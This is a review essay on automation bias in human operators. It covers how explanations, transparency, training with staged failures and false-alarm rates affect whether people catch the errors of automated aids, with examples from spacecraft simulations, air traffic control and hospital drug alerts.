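Explaining an aid's errors doesn't make it more reliable, even if the errors now make sense to the operator. If a detector has been wrong in 40 of 200 photographs, and the operator learns that it confuses shadows with people, the best estimate for the next photograph is still a 20% chance of error until the operator checks it for shadows. The estimate should then rise if there are some and fall if there are none.

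The group's earlier experiment, published in 2002, suggests that simply knowing how many errors an assistant made can reassure people. According to Du and colleagues, participants viewed 200 pictures with an automated or a human assistant, and half of them then learned how many errors it had made. Those who learned the total rated both kinds of assistant more favourably than those who did not. People remember errors better than uneventful successes, so the true number may have been lower than they expected.

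An explanation is therefore likely to reassure operators when they have seen errors and begun to underestimate the aid, or when they cannot see the cause of the errors while using it. A courier who learns that the height sensor fails in heavy rain can distrust it on wet days and rely on it on dry ones. A courier who is told that "different map suppliers use different standards" cannot use this to decide when to distrust the unit, but may now think it is well engineered and has an understandable problem.

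### Showing the reasoning behind each recommendation

*Automation transparency* means showing the operator how an aid arrived at its output. This could let operators see what caused a particular error, so that the explanation does more than reassure them. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested transparency in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). Their 193 participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one of the vehicles based on travel time, fuel consumption and visibility to others. Its information was fully accurate in either 65% or 90% of missions.

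All participants learned that the aid made errors by leaving out an environmental factor, such as a thunderstorm, or miscalculating its effect. Half saw only the aid's final scores for each vehicle. The other half also saw which factors the aid had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If the aid had left out a thunderstorm, the storm's symbol was missing from the chart, though the map on the same screen still showed the storm.

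The fuller display helped when the recommendation was right. Participants using it both accepted the recommended vehicle and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate in 94% of such missions, versus 88% with the simpler display. They also took 13.5 seconds to make correct decisions instead of 18. The improvement occurred mostly with the less reliable aid. Because the score required both answers to be correct, part of the improvement may have come from participants detecting harmless errors in the information more often, rather than accepting correct advice more often.

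The fuller display made no significant difference to how often participants rejected wrong recommendations. With the aid that was usually accurate, they rejected 65% of them when they saw the full calculation and 67% when they did not. They followed the remaining third or so, although they knew the two ways the aid failed and the fuller display showed evidence of the failure. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the calculation less closely when the aid was usually right, but they did not track where people looked, so participants may instead have looked at the calculation and misunderstood it.

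Transparency can even cause errors. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, an experiment with nearly 600 people, participants more often reported a target that wasn't there when they used a "transparent" version of a detection aid. This happened when the aid was right 33% or 66% of the time, although the evidence at 33% was weak. At 83%, transparency made no difference. In Gegoff's experiment, transparency helped people most with the less reliable aid, so reliability alone can't explain the difference between the studies. "Transparent" can describe many displays, and one that exposes a missing thunderstorm is easier to use than one that merely adds information about a doubtful result.

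Explanations from chatbots raise the same problem, because they are usually arguments for the answer and rarely show the user how to find a mistake in it. In the experiment reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues in which explanations made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, people also thought the explained answers were better and asked fewer follow-up questions about them.

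## Does training with real failures do more than being told about them?

Drivers on the Volvo test track had learned about their car's limits but had only seen it drive almost faultlessly, and more than a quarter of them hit the obstacle. Perhaps knowing that an aid can fail changes what people do only once they have seen it fail. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in several experiments. Everyone who worked with their aid heard that it could fail, and some also saw it fail before the test event.

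### The simulated spacecraft

The participants were engineering students who supervised AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its subsystems normally keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other cabin conditions within a target range automatically. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor breaks, and the student has to identify the cause and order the right repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and the student has to control the affected subsystem manually in the meantime.

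An automated aid helps with this. When it detects a fault, a master alarm comes on and the aid displays a diagnosis. Most versions also list recommended steps. The aid can miss a fault, so that the alarm doesn't come on while conditions in the cabin get worse, or it can detect a fault but misdiagnose it.

Students can catch both kinds of failure because they can look up tank levels, flow rates and recent trends without the aid. Each reading appears only after a mouse click and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer can log what a student looks up and when. This means the researchers don't have to rely on students' own accounts of whether they checked. Students also have two small side tasks, noting down a value every minute and clicking on a symbol whenever it appears, so checking competes with other work.

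### Missed faults in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared two groups, with 23 students in the final analysis. All of them first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand, then practised with the aid for an hour on another day. The experimenters told everyone that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it.

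The aid handled all ten practice faults correctly for one group of students, but for the other group it missed two and diagnosed the other eight correctly. To make sure the second group noticed the misses, the experimenters had them record every fault and gave them feedback on their records after each 20-minute unit.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

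| Event in the test | Error | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth fault, no alarm | Overlooked it | 80% | 18% |
| Thirteenth fault, no alarm | Overlooked it | 22% | 18% |
| Fourteenth fault, false diagnosis | Followed it | About three in four | About three in four |

These percentages come from very few people. The 18% is two students out of eleven. The 80% and 22% fit eight out of ten and two out of nine, so the figures for the warning-only group apparently leave out a few of its members. But the difference at the first missed fault is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, even in groups this small (*p* < 0.01).

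The click log shows that the training made students watch the system more closely while the alarm was silent, which is necessary for noticing a fault that the aid has missed. In the quiet two minutes before each of the first nine faults, students who had experienced missed faults in training looked up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the other group.

The warning-only group caught up after a single failure, probably because the students learned from it. The thirteenth fault may have been easier to notice than the tenth, but the other group did equally well on both. Training with failures lets operators experience their first failure in a simulation, where missing a fault does no harm, whereas the first missed fault in a real control room may cause an accident.

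Because both groups heard the same warning, the experiment measures what experience adds to a warning, not what the warning achieved by itself.

### Doubt about one function only

The false diagnosis came last. By then, all 23 students had heard that the aid could fail and had worked through at least two faults it missed, but 17 of them (74%) still ordered the wrong repair.

Because of this order, the last event is a poor comparison between students with and without experience of failure. The first nine faults allow a better comparison because only one group had seen the aid fail by then. On average, students looked up 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis before ordering the repair, with no difference between the groups. Experiencing missed faults in training had made students monitor more closely when the aid was silent, but it had not made them check its diagnoses more.

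More checking would probably have helped. Students who eventually caught the false diagnosis had looked up 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. How carefully students checked diagnoses was unrelated to how closely they watched the system when the alarm was silent, and students who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other.

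Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had already tested training with false diagnoses in work published in 2006 and 2008. Bahner and colleagues report that this work found the reverse pattern. Students who had met false diagnoses in training checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly in the test than students who had only heard that failures might occur, but they did not look up more readings while the aid was silent. The second finding deserves less weight because it came from an exploratory analysis, but the 2008 experiment with missed faults was designed to test the same idea and supported it.

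Muir and Moray (1996) had found that distrust spreads from one function of a system to another. The Berlin students' distrust did not spread in this way, which Bahner and colleagues regard as desirable because an operator who can tell a weak function from a sound one doesn't waste effort checking the sound one. That is true if the other function really is sound, but these students had been told that failures could occur and that they should cross-check the aid, and its diagnoses did turn out to be fallible. Operators who experience failures in one function learn to watch for those failures, but may go on following errors from another function.

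Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every main function. That is easy for an aid that only raises alarms and makes diagnoses. It is harder for a system with dozens of functions, and impossible when nobody knows all the ways the system can fail.

### One false diagnosis at the start

A larger experiment tested whether people who have seen an automated aid give one false diagnosis are less likely to follow a second. It appears in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) and, alongside another experiment, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). The 88 students had practised finding faults by hand. They were told that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it.

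For half the students, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the last, wrong one | No earlier failure | Wrong diagnosis at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

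An early failure cut commission errors by about three quarters. The researchers' test gives *p* < 0.03, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.05, so the evidence is moderate. As in the missed-fault experiment, a failure made people better at catching the same kind of failure later.

The early failure also made students' trust in the aid, which they rated on a ten-point scale, fall sharply. Their trust recovered slowly as correct diagnoses accumulated, but they did not check less as it returned. Over two hours, students who had met a failure at the start looked up 97% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for those who had not.

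The extra checking seems to have added little time, because the two groups took about equally long to accept or reject a diagnosis. The small gap between 92% and 97% can be compatible with a fourfold difference in errors, because skipping one crucial reading is enough to miss a wrong diagnosis, and some students in both 2012 experiments looked up everything they needed and followed the aid anyway.

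In the other experiment that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012, students were warned about an aid but had not seen it fail. Forty-two students used one of three versions of the aid, and another 14 worked without any. Those with an aid were told that it would be highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed it, whereas 13 of the 14 without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

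The aid was still useful. On the 18 faults that it diagnosed correctly, students who used it were right almost every time, while unaided students were right 91% of the time. Over all 19 faults, that comes to about 18.6 correct diagnoses with the aid and 17.3 without. Students who had heard the warning therefore discounted the aid selectively, accepting nearly all of its correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice more than half the time.

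Warned students in the Berlin experiments did much the same task after much the same warning, but the rate at which they followed a first wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% in one experiment to 43% in another. In the two 2008 experiments, where half of the students had met failures in training, the overall rates were 21% and 74%. Each person saw only one or two wrong diagnoses, so details such as how hard a particular fault is to recognise can greatly affect the result. Comparisons between groups in the same experiment are therefore much more informative than comparisons between experiments.

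### Is it true that training cannot prevent automation bias?

Manzey also co-wrote a review with Raja Parasuraman that seems to rule this out. They state in the abstract that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects teams as well as individuals. This claim is based on two aviation experiments, both of which tested explanations, reminders and a second crew member.

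*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) is the journal version of the experiment in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Students who learned about omission and commission errors followed a third fewer wrong directives than students given the ordinary instructions. Their instructors told them to avoid these errors by monitoring the system even without a prompt and by verifying every directive. The practice session lasted five minutes, and Skitka does not describe any staged failures in it.

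Pairs of students did no better than students working alone, although a second person is an obvious safeguard. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other watched the same gauges and map while working through up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The average student or pair missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of the events independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, so pairs would have missed only about 0.6 of the six.

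The multiplication may have kept the second student too busy to watch properly. Skitka also discusses *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. She cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. If each member of a crew assumes the other is checking the aid, two people may check it less than one would.

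Mosier and colleagues ran the parallel experiment with professional pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center and published it in 2001 as *Aircrews and automation bias*. The crews also kept making these errors, despite on-screen prompts and explicit training to verify the automation. Skitka points out that all the pilots flew in pairs. Without a group of pilots flying alone for comparison, the experiment could not show whether the second pilot helped.

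The claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is therefore correct only in the narrow sense that no training in these experiments eliminated the errors. Even among the Berlin students who had already met a false diagnosis, two of 44 followed the next one. But Skitka's explanations and the staged failures in Berlin did make some errors less common, and many readers will take "cannot be prevented" to mean that training is useless. Manzey himself recommended in the 2012 paper that training designers consider giving operators practical experience of failures.

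According to the same review, "simple practice" cannot overcome complacency. This is easier to reconcile with the Berlin results, because practice with an aid that works is quite different from practice with one that fails. The warning-only group in the missed-fault experiment practised for as long as the other group, but only with a perfect aid.

### Why a lecture and a failure teach different things

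Skitka's lecture reduced only commission errors, while missed faults in the Berlin training reduced only omission errors. One possible reason is that a directive on the screen reminds people to verify it, but nothing prompts them to check when an alarm fails to sound. To catch missed faults, they have to keep checking unprompted, perhaps for an hour, and a lecture may not be enough to sustain that. The Berlin students who had experienced a silent alarm in training did keep checking. This is a guess, because the tasks differed in many ways and no experiment has directly compared a lecture with a staged failure.

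The tasks also differed in what happened after an error. On Skitka's flight task, a gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, so a student could overlook it and finish the session without learning of the mistake. In AutoCAMS, a fault that the student overlooked drove the system into a critical state, and in training the experimenter's feedback also made sure that students knew. Skitka's students also worked with an aid that failed, twelve times each, but they may have learned nothing from many of these failures because they never noticed them.

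If this is right, operators don't reliably learn from experience on the job where errors stay hidden, but a trainer can make up for this by revealing the errors afterwards, as the Berlin experimenters did.

### Courses about AI

The teacher of a course on using AI at work can explain that a language model sometimes gives wrong answers, or can set a problem that the model gets wrong and let the learners find out. Explanation alone has a poor record here too. In a 2023 experiment with consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some participants a training overview, but it did not protect them on a task that the model got wrong. Those models are long out of date, but people may still accept plausible answers about as readily as they did then.

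In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues studied physicians who had training in AI and received flawed advice from a chatbot. The trial is useful to hospitals that rely on an AI course as their main safeguard, because it tests the physicians whom the course is supposed to protect from such errors. Measuring the effect of the course itself requires a comparison with untrained physicians who receive the same flawed advice on the same cases.

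The Berlin results suggest that a course should include wrong answers for learners to catch, but they also suggest limits to this training. If people doubt only the function that failed, a physician who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference may still accept its dosage calculation. The Berlin students could recognise a wrong diagnosis because they had spent hours learning to make diagnoses by hand. Someone who can't judge an answer independently will learn from a staged failure that the chatbot can be wrong, but not how to tell when it is.

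### How long the effect lasts

In the Berlin tests, students worked with the aid for about two hours at most, so we can learn little from these experiments about what happens after a month. Students who had met an early failure kept up their checking within those two hours, but the error counts are less reassuring. After five correct diagnoses, there were six errors among students who had not met an earlier failure and none among those who had. After 20, there were three and two. The number of correct diagnoses had no statistically significant effect, and with 22 students in each group, the shrinking gap could easily be chance, though it could also mean that the benefit of an early failure was starting to fade.

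Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops. In the first, each correct output raises an operator's trust a little, so the operator checks less. Usually nothing bad happens, which encourages even less checking. In the second, a failure lowers trust, so the operator checks more. Failures had a much stronger effect than correct outputs, since it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the trust lost after one failure. If an aid fails only once in 1,000 outputs, checking can decline for a very long time before another failure reverses the trend. They acknowledge that such effects develop over months or years in real workplaces, while a laboratory can only imitate them within hours.

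The obvious remedy would be to repeat the staged failures from time to time. These experiments don't show how often an operator would need that, because no participant came back weeks later for a second test or a refresher.

### Does it make people reject good advice?

Training with failures could also make operators reject correct outputs. In the 2012 experiment, the early failure reduced the share of students who followed the last diagnosis, which was wrong, by 16 percentage points. Some of them had received 20 correct diagnoses between the two failures. If there are 20 correct diagnoses for every wrong one and both mistakes are equally serious, rejecting an additional 0.8% of correct diagnoses would cancel the benefit. The researchers compared the groups' trust, checking and response to the wrong diagnosis, but not how often they rejected correct diagnoses.

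Staged failures are unlikely to make students reject many more correct diagnoses in this task. A student who doubts a correct diagnosis can confirm it by looking up the readings, which takes a few clicks, and the repair still goes ahead. Checking was harder in the experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, where people looked for camouflaged soldiers, and those who had seen an aid make errors came to distrust even reliable aids. Staged failures are therefore safest where operators have a quick and conclusive check. Without one, they may produce the same blanket discounting as a strongly worded warning.

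Operators can also check too much. In the missed-fault experiment, the aid missed two of ten faults in training, and the students who saw this later looked up almost five more readings a minute than the others. At that rate, an operator would look up more than 2,000 extra readings in an eight-hour shift. This may be reasonable if the aid really misses one fault in five, but it is probably a waste of attention if it misses one in 1,000. Trainers have to stage failures more often than they occur in practice, or trainees would hardly ever see one, so trainers also need to explain how rare failures really are.

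## What do operators do with alarms they know are often false?

The Berlin students saw their aid go wrong only when the experimenters staged a failure. People who work with alarms may see a false one several times a shift, so they learn that the alarm is unreliable without being told by a manual or trainer. The usual danger is then that they discount the alarm too much and ignore it when there is a real problem.

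Designers accept false alarms because a missed fire or collision is so much worse, and when problems are rare, even a good alarm system produces a low proportion of true alarms. People who have met many false alarms tend to respond to later alarms slowly or not at all. This is called the *cry-wolf effect*, the subject of a 1984 book by Shlomo Breznitz. In an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995), cited in Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek's *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (2014), people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

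### Responding to the share of alarms that is true

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) had 138 students at the University of Central Florida work on other tasks while alarms sounded. Either 25, 50 or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, responding to about one in four alarms when 25% were true and three in four when 75% were. Psychologists call this *probability matching*. The other students responded to all of the alarms or none. More urgent alarms and harder tasks changed the response rates only modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) later published the same result in a journal article, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

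Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is usually a poor policy. Suppose that 75 of 100 alarms are true and the operator, who can't tell which, responds to 75 of them at random. About 56 of those responses are to true alarms, and the operator also correctly ignores about six of the 25 false ones. That makes 62 or 63 correct decisions, compared with 75 if the operator had responded to every alarm. In general, if a share *p* of alarms is true, matching gives a share *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of correct decisions.

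| True alarms (of 100) | Correct decisions if the operator matches | If the operator responds to all | If the operator ignores all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 82 | 90 | 10 |
| 75 | 62.5 | 75 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 62.5 | 25 | 75 |
| 10 | 82 | 10 | 90 |

Matching is still not the best policy when collisions are worse than detours. Suppose the courier obeys a random 19% of the chimes, the share that is true. Leaving aside the low bridges where the unit stays silent, the losses equal about 764 detours if a collision is 20 times as bad as a detour, compared with 190 for obeying every chime. If a collision is only twice as bad, the losses equal 109 detours, compared with 90 for ignoring every chime. The losses from a random mixture always fall between those from always obeying and always ignoring, so mixing can't beat the better of those two policies.

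Answering only some alarms makes more sense if the operator can tell true alarms from false ones well enough. Responding occasionally is also somewhat useful as a test, because an operator who ignores every alarm may never find out that a technician has repaired the alarm system.

### Averages that hide individual strategies

Manzey and colleagues found much less matching than Bliss did. In their first experiment, 56 students supervised a simulated chemical plant, where a red light came on when an automated system classified a container as faulty. The students could send the container back for rework or let it pass, but could not check it. They also had to do mental arithmetic to order supplies. The red light was right 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

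In the second half of the session, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to nearly all of them when 70 or 90% were. At the lower rates, most students did not match their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, although the group averages came close to it. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms and three responded to every one. The other 16 responded to some and ignored the rest, and they tended to respond more often than matching would predict, averaging 20, 47 and 66% when 10, 30 and 50% of alarms were true.

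The students who ignored nearly every alarm were using the best strategy under the scoring rules. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so ignoring alarms gave the highest score when 10 or 30% were true. At 50%, it gave the same score as responding and left more time for the arithmetic. This is an extreme cry-wolf effect, but it would be a mistake only if missing a faulty container mattered more than the two-point penalty. It probably would in a real plant, so Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm where a miss would have very serious consequences and they cannot check the alarms.

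Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, found a similar split among 41 students who searched drone photographs for people with an automated aid. The aid was right 70% of the time when it gave an alarm and 84% of the time when it stayed silent. By the last quarter of the session, about half of a group of 31 students were following more than 90% of alarms without checking, and the rest of that group were following less than 10%. Across all 41 students, the average rose from 29% in the first quarter to 54% in the last, which again looks like a group approaching the true rate of 70%.

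Schuler and Yang say the low scorers discarded the aid. Their measure can't show this, because a careful student who looked at the photographs after every alarm would get the same score as a neglectful one who ignored every alarm.

It isn't clear why Bliss found so many more people who matched. Manzey's students had 100 practice trials with feedback and then read the alarm's true record, which may have made the best policy easier to see. The chance to check alarms also matters. Manzey and colleagues report that Bliss later reviewed his own studies and found that at most 12% of people used an all-or-none strategy when they could check alarms, compared with up to 52% when they could not.

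### What happens when operators can check

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 other students a way to check each container against a heat image that was always accurate. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, no student ignored more than 90% of the alarms, and the students checked most of them.

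The students therefore did better when the alarms were less reliable. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but on 87% when 90% were true, because they often obeyed the more reliable alarm without checking. They accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of passing a faulty one, although both mistakes carried a two-point penalty. This caution may have come from everyday life, where ignoring a true alarm is much harder to excuse than responding to a false one.

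Manzey and colleagues call the frequent checking of mostly false alarms "over-checking", since it took time from the other task. In the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, students placed about 61 orders per block of 100 containers, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. But the experiment's scoring suggests that most of the checking was worthwhile. The 14 lost orders were worth 21 points. With 30% true alarms, checking an alarm earned an average of 1.2 points more than ignoring it, and a block contained about 47 alarms, so checking them all gained about 56 points. The exception was the group with 10% true alarms, where checking them all gained about 17 points, slightly less than the lost orders were worth. This comparison is rough because it is between different groups of students.

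Two further experiments, with 60 students each, made checking less attractive. When a check took 14 seconds instead of eight, students checked slightly less, but only three ignored more than 80% of alarms. Giving students a third task to do at the same time reduced checking more. Students whose alarms were 90% false now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%.

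People may thus treat the same alarm differently depending on how busy they are, even if their beliefs about it don't change. If staff ignore an unreliable alarm, their employer could give them a quicker way to check whether it is real, or less other work. Either might help more than reminding them that some of the alarms are real.

### Do false alarms also spoil the silence?

Joachim Meyer, who introduced the distinction between compliance and trust in silence, argued that compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and trust in silence on the share of silences that are safe. If the courier's unit starts to chime at 40% of harmless bridges instead of 20%, the share of chimes that are true falls from 19% to 11%, while the share of silences that occur at a low bridge rises only from 0.7% to 0.9%. The courier then has good reason to trust the chimes less, but almost no reason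 to worry more when the unit is silent.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) tested whether people separate the two in this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm announced all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The experimenters told students with an imperfect alarm which kind of error to expect.

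The false alarms reduced compliance. Students who were used to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to report a failure when the alarm was true, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm and 0.37 for those with the alarm that missed failures. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were probably reading the gauge first rather than ignoring the alarm, which is sensible when only 40 of 72 alarms are true. But this did not always help, since they also accepted 35% of the false alarms and were slower than students with no aid, who reported the same failures in 0.91 seconds.

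Dixon and colleagues measured trust in silence through the joystick task, since a student who trusts the silence can concentrate on steering until the alarm sounds. Before the alarm, the average steering error was 243 for the group with false alarms and 182 for the group with misses, compared with 98 and 131 for the two groups with no aid or a perfect one. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely trust its silence, yet they apparently kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage both compliance and trust in silence, while misses damage only trust in silence. With only seven or eight people in each group, the difference between 243 and 182 could be chance.

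The steering result may reflect preparation instead of distrust. The false-alarm group heard an alarm in 72 of 80 trials, always within the first 12 seconds. These students knew they would almost certainly have to judge the gauge soon, so they may have looked at it early to prepare. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation and object that the students' decisions were slow, but people can prepare and still find a difficult gauge slow to read. The researchers also analyzed the silent trials alone, but this doesn't settle the matter because students could not know in advance which trials would be silent.

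In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler avoided this problem by varying the predictive value of alarms and "all clear" signals separately. Sixty students at Ben-Gurion University searched blurred images for the digit 3. Two seconds before each image, they saw either a red cue predicting the digit or a green cue predicting its absence, so an "all clear" was as visible as an alarm. After every image, the students learned whether they had been right. Both cues were sometimes wrong in all four groups.

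For two groups of students, the red cue was right 90% of the time, and the green cue was right either 75% or 95% of the time. Both groups responded to the red cue in about the same way. For the other two groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time and the red cue varied in the same way. Students whose red cue was right 95% of the time relied on the green cue, but those whose red cue was right only 75% of the time showed no sign of using it, compared with how they judged images without a cue (*p* = 0.004 for the difference between the groups).

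This is stronger evidence than the steering errors that false alarms can make people trust the absence of an alarm less. The green cue was right nine times in ten in both groups, so the students who disregarded it ignored useful information about images they could barely read. This is also a clear case of blanket discounting. In every group, people with both the image and the cue did worse than they would have by following the cue alone. The lack of an effect in the other direction is less certain, because a comparison of 30 people could have missed a modest effect.

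Wiczorek and colleagues designed their study so that false alarms and misses were equally visible, so the asymmetry could not be due to false alarms being more noticeable. They suggest that people fear missing a problem more than responding needlessly. Any sign that the system is poor would then make people unwilling to do nothing, whichever cue it came from.

### Evidence from 2026 on the type of error

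Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) also made false alarms and misses equally noticeable in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Participants whose aid tended to miss problems complied more with its alarms, while those whose aid tended to give false alarms trusted its silence more. People therefore discounted mainly the output that was failing, as Meyer argued they should. This is consistent with the earlier findings, because false alarms could reduce compliance most and still somewhat reduce trust in silence.

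The participants' stated trust fell by a similar amount with either kind of error. In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a presentation of the same work, Yamani (2025) compares a perfect aid with aids that were 70% reliable. He reports that trust statistically accounted for the effect of errors on whether participants responded to alarms, but not for their effect on whether participants relied on the aid's silence. A manager who only asked operators how much they trusted an aid would not learn whether they had stopped answering its alarms or relying on its silence, and those problems have different remedies.

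Distrust can also spread from one device to another. In Jackson's (2026) *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, people supervised two drones at once while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone had low reliability, people trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. The Berlin students, by contrast, learned to watch for missed faults but kept accepting diagnoses from the same aid. People may be more likely to judge two drones together, because they look alike and do the same job, than an alarm and a diagnosis.

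### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

Laboratory alarms sound far more often than most real ones, and a student who ignores one puts nobody in danger. Air traffic control offers a test with professionals and real consequences. Its computers raise a *conflict alert* when the projected paths of two aircraft bring them too close together. Investigators have partly attributed some collisions to controllers who had grown used to false alerts.

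Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. If controllers learn to ignore alerts that are often false, those at the centres with the most false alerts should neglect true ones most often.

Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts without a response, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that these were true alerts, and responses were no slower. A conference paper on the same research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, which counted 497 alerts at five facilities, adds that aircraft came too close together no more often where false alerts were more common. The extra non-responses therefore look like selective discounting, since more false alerts mean more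 alerts that a competent controller should leave alone.

Controllers can do this because they have the radar display in front of them. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they had already seen the conflict. Like Manzey's students with the heat image, they can check an alert against other evidence, but they don't have to stop other work to do it. More than half of the alerts were also true, well above the rate at which Getty's participants slowed down. And the possible loss is so large that even a doubtful alert is worth checking.

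The exceptions were conflicts that were harder to visualise. In these, controllers complied less with the alerting system and trusted it more when it gave no alert. An alert could help most in these cases, because the controller is least likely to spot the problem alone. Wickens and colleagues therefore suggested modifying the system to deal with conflicts that are hard to visualise, though they saw no need for major changes to the alert's calculations.

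Their result doesn't rule out the cry-wolf effect in air traffic control. The study compared only a few centres, which may have differed in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. A controller who neglects one true alert in several hundred could cause an accident, and a sample of this size might not reveal neglect that rare. The study also covered only alerts to controllers who direct aircraft between airports. Other controllers may have less time or a poorer picture of the traffic.

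*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examines 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, roughly one a day, in a system with more than 11 kinds of alarm. It warns that if frequent false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms, controllers may come to disregard those alarms too. An organisation can also discount an alarm by switching it off for everyone, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the altitude alarm at Guam.

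### Overridden drug alerts

Hospital prescribing software shows an alert when, for example, a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, and doctors are known for overriding a great many. Wickens and colleagues say that false alarms cause cry-wolf behaviour in health care, in contrast to air traffic control.

A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors neglect alerts, because many alerts concern risks that the doctor has already considered or that don't apply to the patient. Suppose a hospital's software gives 1,000 alerts, 50 of which call for a different prescription, and doctors override 900. With that same 90% override rate, they may have accepted all 50 important alerts and 50 unimportant ones, and so discounted very well, or they may have overridden most of the important ones.

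Researchers can ask experts to review the patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate. This is a much better measure, but a high percentage of appropriate overrides can still be misleading. If doctors overrode 900 of these 1,000 alerts at random, without reading any of them, about 855 of the overrides (95%) would be appropriate, but the doctors would also have overridden about 45 of the 50 alerts that mattered. To tell justified discounting from neglect, a hospital needs to know what share of the important alerts its doctors override, so experts must review accepted alerts as well as overridden ones.

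The number of accepted alerts can overstate their effect, because a doctor may have been about to change the prescription anyway. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2009 study of clinical reminders by Vashitz and colleagues for the point that compliance should be compared with what people do when no alert appears.

Checking an alarm is also harder for doctors than for air traffic controllers, who can see both aircraft on one screen. A doctor may have to find a laboratory result, read about an interaction or ask the patient, often while other patients wait. Manzey's experiments suggest that people are most likely to start dismissing alarms unread when checks are slow and the workload is heavy. A reminder to take alerts seriously would not speed up the checks or reduce the workload.

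### Hearing the false-alarm rate and living with it

Most people in these experiments learned about false alarms by receiving them, and few researchers have compared this with stating the rate in advance. Schuler and Yang told their students nothing about the aid's record. Dixon and colleagues told everyone with an imperfect alarm what type of error it made. Manzey and colleagues gave everyone both practice and the true figures so that neither would bias the results. None of these studies can show what difference it makes to tell people in advance.

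When 70% of alarms were true, most of the informed students in Manzey's first experiment responded to nearly all of them, while Schuler and Yang's uninformed students split into two groups. The students' ability to check alarms, rather than what they were told, could easily explain this difference, because Schuler and Yang's students could check the photographs and Manzey's could not check anything.

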